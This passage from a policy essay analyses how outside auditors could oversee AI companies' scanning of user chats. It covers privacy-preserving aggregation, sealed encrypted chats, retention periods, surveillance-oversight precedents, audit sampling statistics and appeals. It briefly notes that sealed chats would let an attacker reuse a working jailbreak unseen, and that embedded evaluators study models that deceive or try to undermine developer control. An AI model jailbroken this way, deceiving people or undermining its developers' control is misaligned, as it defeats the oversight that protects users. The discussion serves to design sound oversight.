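The designer chooses the number ε, and a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If ε is 1, adding the student's conversation can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, so nobody can learn much about her from the published groups.

The same guarantee also protects an attacker. If the system would produce a false warning about a pathogen once in 1,000 runs, adding one dangerous conversation could raise the chance of a warning to at most about 2.7 in 1,000, so the system would almost certainly miss it. Better software cannot remove this limit, because the method is designed to hide the effect of any single conversation.

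Anthropic has renamed its tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each studied about 250,000 conversations and saw only the grouped results. When grouped results reveal misuse, Anthropic passes them to its Safeguards team.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks before publication trying to identify users from the results. They failed, but linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially. The audit did not cover the company's internal use of the tool. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found that layered protections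 of this kind could still leak private details from a local copy of Clio, and they don't think the audit rules out such leaks.

The pilot also exposed a problem with overseeing monitoring through grouped data alone. A badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and the mistake is hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read them. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one even in ordinary ones. An overseer who relied on such results could wrongly conclude that many of a service's users were dangerous.

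### Chats that the company cannot read

In March 2026 Christakis proposed a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health. The company would not use these chats for training or advertising, would keep them only briefly and would minimise human review. Encryption would enforce much of this, so users would not have to rely on the company's promise. Meta's WhatsApp mode followed in May, and *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* calls it the first mass-market example of confidentiality by design.

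Such systems generally run the model on a processor that encrypts its own memory, so that even the company's engineers can't read it. Before sending anything, the user's device requests a signed fingerprint of the software the processor is running and compares it with that of an approved version. If they match, the device encrypts the message with a key that only this processor can use. The model reads the message and writes its answer inside the processor, which encrypts the answer before sending it back. Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken such protections before.

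A company can't easily report, hand over or leak a conversation that it can't read. If OpenAI had been unable to read its consumer chats, the publishers could not have obtained 108 million of them in readable form. People would also have less reason to avoid asking about an embarrassing symptom.

Someone planning an attack would also choose the sealed mode. The model could still refuse, and a classifier inside the hardware could still block an answer. But if the attacker found a jailbreak that worked, he could use it every day without anyone noticing. The company could not search his other chats, connect his accounts or learn how the jailbreak worked in order to fix it. How much this matters depends on the model. A system that can explain test results but knows little about growing pathogens is a good candidate for sealing, while one that can find and exploit unknown security flaws by itself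 is a poor candidate, at least for anonymous users.

A company could therefore seal only its less dangerous models, or block risky subjects more strictly in sealed chats than in ordinary ones. The student would then have to ask about her pathogen in an ordinary chat, but could keep her medical questions sealed.

The provider could also scan conversations inside the hardware and release only an alert containing a category, a severity and an account number, much as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does for business customers. On the hypothetical service, more than 99% of alerts would concern innocent people, and no reviewer could check which ones. An alert that nobody can check might justify switching the user to a weaker model for the rest of the day, but it should never lead directly to a police referral.

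The hardware could allow review by releasing the flagged conversation only when the company's approver and a member of the outside panel both entered a key. This would restore most of the benefit of human review, but the chat would no longer be truly sealed, since a government could pressure both key-holders to open it. The compromise seems reasonable for the most capable models, as long as the company tells users about it and doesn't advertise the mode as unreadable.

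Sealed hardware could also stop the company from secretly expanding its monitoring, for example to look for drug dealers. If the detection rules are part of the software that the processor fingerprints, changing a rule changes the fingerprint. Users' devices could then reject any version that the panel had not approved.

### Slow misuse and the auditor's records

Deleting records early makes patient attackers harder to detect. An attacker who asks one careful question a week for six months will have 26 conversations, but a company that deletes its safety records after 30 days will never see more than five of them together. Keeping all the text for six months would help the company catch more of these attackers, but it would also reduce everyone else's privacy.

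Keeping scores without text is a better compromise. When the first filter flags a conversation and the second rejects it, the company could keep only the date, category and score, and use software to find accounts where these records accumulate. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method used at Microsoft. The software scores the model's replies instead of the user's messages and adds up the signals over time. It was used to look for behaviour that might harm users psychologically, so nobody knows how well it would work for weapons. But scoring the replies makes sense, because they contain the help that an attacker received.

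Letting scores accumulate would be hard on the student, because her coursework keeps producing them. When a reviewer clears her, the company should delete the score and its copy of the text on a fixed date, but keep a short note such as "cleared: coursework" for longer. This would reverse Anthropic's present limits, which allow a score to be kept longer than the text that explains it. The note could help the next reviewer clear her faster, but it would also help an attacker who had lied about being a student, so it should not stop later flags from reaching a reviewer.

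The periods in the table are judgements, and experience might justify changing them. They apply to the company's safety records, not to the user's own chat history.

| Record | Who can open it | Deleted after |
|---|---|---|
| Scan that found nothing | Nobody, because the company keeps no record | At once |
| Score that only the first filter flagged, without text | Software | Six months |
| Text and score of a cleared flag | Assigned reviewer | 30 days |
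| Note that a reviewer cleared the user | Reviewer of a later flag | Six months |
| Conversation that led to a ban | Appeals staff and investigators | One year |
| Locked copy of a referred account | Police with a warrant | One year, or the end of the case |
| Random sample of reviewed flags | Auditor | One year |
| Log of who opened what, without text | Auditor and internal approver | Five years |

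The last two rows exist because deletion can also hide a company's mistakes. If every cleared conversation disappears after 30 days, an auditor who arrives in the autumn can't tell whether reviewers were careful in the spring. A 1% sample of the invented service's 1,000 daily flags would give the auditor about 3,650 conversations a year. If reviewers made the wrong decision in 5% of cases, the auditor could estimate that rate to within about 0.7 percentage points.

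The sample would provide much less evidence about missed attackers. If reviewers wrongly cleared one in ten of the dangerous conversations that reached them, they would miss about 300 a year, and only about three of those would be in the sample. Keeping everything would solve that, but it would also preserve some 365,000 innocent conversations a year that a future litigant could seek. Planting artificial dangerous conversations in the queue also tests whether reviewers miss real threats, without storing any real user's conversations.

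## Who could audit the monitoring, and with what powers?

Good records are useful only if an auditor can read them and cannot be dismissed by someone who dislikes the findings. The American board that reviews counter-terrorism surveillance had access to secret files for years, but its members had no reliable protection against dismissal.

### What weakened and strengthened the state's overseers

The five-member Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read classified documents but can't order an agency to do anything, so its influence depends on what it publishes. In January 2014 it reported that it could not identify a single case in which the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme the following year. The board was only partly responsible, because Edward Snowden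 had already made the programme notorious, but the programme's defenders found it hard to argue with people who had seen the same classified material.

In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving one member when the board needs three to make decisions. Two of them sued. In May 2025 Reggie Walton, a former presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, ruled that the removals were unlawful, although the statute doesn't expressly protect members from dismissal. An appeals court suspended his ruling that July. The case was still in court in November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to protect the board and warned that the case could affect other agencies.

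The staff kept working and published their report on Section 702 in 2026. Staff can collect numbers without a board, but they would probably find it much harder to accuse their own government of breaking the law.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) has a stronger position because it both inspects agencies and approves their warrants. Agencies must give its inspectors whatever information and help they need, and must report their own errors. Inspections usually end in recommendations, which agencies have reason to follow because they will soon need a Judicial Commissioner to approve another warrant. When MI5 admitted its storage failures in 2019, the Commissioner could demand more from each new application. The weak point is self-reporting, since MI5 had known about those failures for years before admitting them.

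The error reports are valuable partly because they describe what happened to people. Stanley Burnton, who oversaw police access to phone and internet records before IPCO took over in 2017, reported that officers had arrested innocent people after mistakes in tracing internet addresses. A compliance percentage would not have shown those arrests. One wrong digit can be harmless or can lead police to search a family's home, so an auditor has to follow the case to the end to learn what the error did.

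The best evidence on binding powers comes from the Netherlands. In 2020 the CTIVD, which oversees the Dutch intelligence services' operations once they have been approved, found that the services had wrongly kept bulk datasets mostly about people of no interest to them. That finding was only advisory, and ministers did not have the data destroyed. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom then complained to the CTIVD's separate complaints department, whose rulings bind the services. In June 2022 the department ordered them to destroy five datasets. The CTIVD had examined much the same conduct both times, so the power to give orders seems to have made the difference.

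Meanwhile, the Dutch services complained that the TIB, which rules on their requests in advance, was slowing them down. Hackers working for Russia or China can switch servers within hours, and the services needed a new approval to follow them. A temporary law, in force since July 2024 for four years, lets the services follow such a target to a new server without going back to the TIB. In return, the CTIVD can stop an operation while it is running and order the services to delete what they collected. The services' ministers can now appeal the overseers' decisions to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

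Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical member, resigned in 2022 over the plan because he thought it weakened the check in advance. His objection was reasonable, since an order to stop comes after some of the intrusion has happened. Still, giving up some approval in advance for the power to stop monitoring under way looks attractive for an AI company. Outsiders can't approve thousands of flags a week, but an auditor could stop a detection rule that was going wrong.

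### Overseers inside a search of private bank messages

The closest precedent for auditing a company's data is the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began demanding records from SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. The Treasury was looking for a handful of terrorists, but nearly all the messages concerned innocent people.

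SWIFT could not easily refuse the subpoenas, so it negotiated conditions. Analysts had to show a link to terrorism before they searched for a person, and the system logged each search. SWIFT's representatives watched the searches as they happened and could stop any of them. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton audited the programme. When newspapers revealed the programme in 2006, the ACLU and Privacy International objected that Booz Allen was a poor choice of auditor because it earned much of its income from the American government.

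An EU-US agreement in force since August 2010 kept the existing overseers and added one appointed by the European Commission. They can ask for more justification or block a search, and later joint reviews recorded that they had done both. This is unusually strong oversight, because an overseer can stop a search without having to persuade anyone else.

The agreement was much weaker at the earlier stage, when the Treasury requested the data. Europol, the EU's police agency, had to verify that each request was as narrow as possible. Europol's data protection inspectors reported in March 2011 that the written requests were almost identical and too general to check. Europol had approved them all. Treasury officials had explained some details orally, on condition that nobody took notes, so the inspectors had nothing to examine.

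An AI company could easily repeat that mistake by explaining a new detection rule to its approver in a meeting. If the only record says "approved after discussion", the auditor can confirm little more than that the meeting took place. The SWIFT comparison is less helpful for deciding who should monitor the searches. SWIFT's representatives were checking on the Treasury, a separate organization. An AI company both holds the conversations and searches them, so its own employees could not provide the same independent check.

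### Evaluators now working inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to admit outsiders, though mainly to study the models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

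METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, shows how much redaction can remove. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it described in October. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much is missing.

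METR's remit at Anthropic covers models, safety practices and risk management. That is broad enough to include the monitoring of users, but there is little sign that METR examines it in practice. The October assessment was about research, and Anthropic encourages its staff to treat the METR team like colleagues who work on alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend). If METR did examine user monitoring, redacting customer data would be sensible, since a public report does not need to include users' chats. But the redactions must not hide how many users staff wrongly investigated.

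OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November 2026. The initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards "for models during training and internal use", according to OpenAI's text as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). They therefore don't cover how OpenAI scans its customers' conversations or who reads them.

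The individual assignments confirm this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. METR has provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's "monitors", but these programs watch AI models for misbehaviour.

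The conditions on assessors' access still matter, because a company would probably start from them if it let someone audit user monitoring. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, objecting that the assessments' scopes were very narrow and that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

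Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. That limit may be tolerable for tests of a model, because assessors can rerun them, but it would be much worse for privacy audits. At Ring, a colleague noticed that an employee was watching women's videos. If a reviewer at an AI company told an auditor a similar story under Apollo's terms, the auditor couldn't publish it until the company confirmed it or the auditor found proof in a log. The auditor could at least say that the company had refused to confirm something.

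OpenAI also wrote the terms of reference. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published four areas and seven principles it wanted outside assessors to follow, including time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is reasonable for a jailbreak that anyone could copy, but there is little reason to delay a report that staff have been reading conversations without permission, once the company has stopped them.

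### What an audit would check

An auditor with proper access to the hypothetical service, with its 100 million conversations a day and 1,000 flags, could realistically carry out the following programme. Most of it requires very little reading.

| What the auditor checks | How much | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that a reviewer cleared | 300 a month, at random | Careless decisions, late deletion |
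| Banned accounts | 300 every three months, at random | Innocent people who lost the service |
| Account searches | One in ten, plus every search by name | Weak reasons, searches that went too far |
| Referrals | All | Missing context, excess information |
| Unflagged conversations | 300 a month, without reading them | Leftover copies, unexplained access |
| Conversations that only the first filter flagged | Software rereads one day's worth every three months | Attackers whom the filters missed |
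| Planted test conversations | 300 a year | How many attackers the system catches |
| Access log | All entries, by software | Reading without an assigned case |

The figure of 300 comes from a simple calculation. If the true error rate is e and the auditor draws n cases at random, then:

chance of finding no errors = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases is about 4.9%. An auditor who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, dividing three by the number of cases gives a close approximation of this upper limit, so 3,000 cases with no errors would put the rate below about 0.1%. If the auditor finds three errors in 300 cases, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%.

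The total number of cases hardly affects how precisely an auditor can estimate the error rate from a random sample. If an auditor examined a random 300 of the 11.4 million bans that Anthropic imposed in the first half of 2026 and found 15 to be wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5%, or about 570,000 wrongful bans, with a plausible range of roughly 320,000 to 920,000. This review would take a few days and provide more information about wrongful bans than almost 400,000 appeals did.

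The company must not choose the audit sample, or learn which cases are in it before staff decide them. In one safe method, the company sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of the day's complete list of flags, and the auditor then picks random positions on the list. If the company later removes an embarrassing case, the list will no longer match its fingerprint.

Random sampling is a poor way to find **missed attackers**. In the invented example, about two dangerous conversations get past the filters each day, out of 100 million. The auditor would have to read about 160 million conversations to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Reading 300 and finding none dangerous would show only that the rate was below 1%, which was already known.

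Unflagged conversations are also worth sampling to check whether the company keeps its promises about them. It may have promised that a scan that finds nothing leaves no record and that no employee opens the conversation. The auditor can test both promises by checking the storage system and the log, without reading what the user wrote.

It makes more sense to look for missed attacks among the conversations that the first filter flags and the second rejects, where they are likely to be. There are about 99,000 of these a day, including an average of about 0.9 dangerous ones. Four days' worth would have about a 97% chance of including at least one dangerous conversation. That many conversations would be far too many for people to read, but a slower and more capable model than the filters could reread them all and pass a few to the auditor. The model might make the same mistakes as the filters.

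**Planted test conversations** avoid this problem because the auditor knows the right answer. If the system catches 81% of 300 planted attacks, its true detection rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 76% and 85%. That estimate doesn't cover other kinds of attack, and an attacker may try something no tester has imagined, so outside specialists should write new cases every year. Some cases should be harmless. For instance, one modelled on the microbiology student's conversation would test whether reviewers notice the seminar.

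The auditor should also have two reviewers judge the same cases separately. Simple **agreement** can be very misleading here. Suppose each reviewer clears 95% of flags and escalates 5%. If they decided at random in those proportions, they would still agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

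Suppose two reviewers read the same 500 cases, each escalates 25, and they agree on 92% of the 500. Only five cases would be escalated by both, and κ would be only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Whether the company investigated a user would then depend mostly on which reviewer opened the file. The company would need to clarify its criteria before adding reviewers.

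A **tamper-evident log** makes it hard for a company to hide that an employee has read a user's conversations. Each entry includes a fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later deletes the entry showing that a manager opened a student's account, the fingerprints after it stop matching. The auditor receives the latest fingerprint every night, so the company can't recalculate the whole chain unnoticed. The log doesn't help if the access was never recorded, so the company should encrypt stored conversations and release the key for one only after the system has written an entry.

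Much of this should be public. Each company could publish how many conversations its staff read, how many accounts they searched and how many users they referred, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses now. The auditor's error rates, the share of planted attacks that the system missed and the number of emergency searches should be published too. The auditor should set the counting rules beforehand. The FBI's query figures are hard to interpret partly because the government changed what it counted.

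### Notice, appeal and compensation

An audit improves the system but doesn't help the individual users who have been wronged, most of whom don't know they have been. British law requires the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to tell someone about an error only if it caused them significant prejudice or harm and telling them is in the public interest. A breach of their human rights isn't enough by itself. The rule avoids alarming many people about trivial errors, but it leaves the Commissioner to judge how much harm a stranger has suffered.

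A company's users are told even less, as Cheon and colleagues found for referrals. Once any danger had passed, a company could send a short notice saying that a person had read one of the user's conversations and found nothing wrong. On the invented service, that would mean 1,000 notices a day. A real attacker who had posed as a student would also learn that the lie had worked, so the notice should come some months later and not identify the conversation. The company might need to wait longer after a referral, but a panel member should have to agree to the delay and review it regularly.

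The Investigatory Powers Tribunal is one example of a body that hears complaints about secret surveillance. Complaining is free, and people don't have to prove that an agency watched them, which hardly anyone could do. The tribunal can demand the agency's documents, hear the case in secret, cancel a warrant, order records destroyed and award compensation. In 2022 it awarded about £229,000 to Kate Wilson, an activist whom an undercover police officer had deceived into a relationship. In December 2024 it awarded £4,000 each to two journalists in Northern Ireland after police unlawfully spied on them to find a source.

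People who lose learn only that the tribunal has made no determination in their favour. That could mean that nobody watched them or that someone watched them lawfully. The answer protects real secrets, but it must be maddening to receive. An AI company has less need to be this vague. A complaints body with access to the log could normally tell the student that a reviewer had read one conversation in March, and withhold that only if an investigation was still open.

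Users know when they have been banned, so what they mainly need is a fair appeal. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service that suspends an account has to explain which facts and which rule it relied on, whether software made the decision and how to challenge it. Online platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and they may not let software alone decide those complaints. A user who is still unhappy can go to a certified outside body, although its decisions don't bind the platform. These extra duties apply to services that spread users' content to the public, so they probably don't cover private chats with an AI. Someone banned from a chatbot may therefore have weaker appeal rights than someone banned from a social network, even if they lose years of work.

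The GDPR gives people a right to compensation for unlawful processing, including for distress. Few could afford to bring such a case, or to use the right to sue that de Mello Barreto proposes, and the loss is hard to value. For ordinary mistakes, a fixed remedy would work better. The company would restore the account, remove the flag and, after a mistaken referral, tell the police in writing that it was wrong. If companies also paid $50 for each ban they reversed, Anthropic's 42,000 reversals in the first half of 2026 would have cost it $2.1 million. Fraudsters would appeal against bans on fake accounts to collect the money, so the payment would have to be limited to verified customers. Claims for larger losses, such as those caused by an arrest, should go to a court or tribunal.

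### Who appoints the auditor, and who else gets to read?

At present, the companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR largely meets these criteria because it is funded by donations, although it accepts free access and model use from the companies it assesses. It reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it isn't short of money. But it still needs a company's invitation to carry out an assessment, and a company that disliked one report could decline to arrange another.

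There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are appointed matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and many of the readings came out just under the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories went on to pollute less. The researchers made several changes together, so the study doesn't show which had the largest effect. Pollution is also easier to measure than a reviewer's judgement, so the results may not fully apply to audits of conversation monitoring.

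The Digital Services Act makes auditors only partly independent of the platforms they audit, because the platform still picks the firm. Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit each year, the fee can't depend on the result, and the same auditor can't stay for more than ten years.

Having the government appoint auditors would solve that problem but create others. The Oversight Board lost its quorum because the president could remove its members. If a state-appointed auditor read Americans' private chats, that might also count as a government search, and users could reasonably fear that the auditor would pass information to the police. The best arrangement is probably to pay private auditors from a levy on AI companies, graded by company size. A body independent of both the companies and ministers would assign the auditors at random from an approved list, for a fixed term of perhaps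 three years. The panel that authorises detection rules should have no say in these assignments, because the auditors have to check the panel's work too.

A company could agree to most of this by contract but later let the contract lapse, and only legislation would oblige a reluctant company to admit an auditor. The law should let the auditor order the company to delete data, end an account search or stop staff from reading conversations under a faulty rule. These orders should be open to quick appeal in court, as in the Netherlands. The auditor shouldn't be able to make the company switch off the software that blocks dangerous answers. A mistaken order would then deprive the company of some information about an attacker for a few days, but wouldn't force it to help him.

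Auditing exposes private conversations to more people. For cleared flags, auditors in the programme above would read 3,600 conversations a year, about 1% of the innocent ones that reviewers have already read. That seems justified to learn whether reviewers handled the other 99% carefully. Auditors are also targets for attackers. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Auditors should therefore read conversations on the company's machines, with names hidden, and take away only their scores and notes.

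Grouped data would expose even less, but in Anthropic's pilot for outside researchers, the company collected the data for them. This arrangement would not suit an auditor who suspected the company of hiding something, because the company would be producing the evidence about itself.
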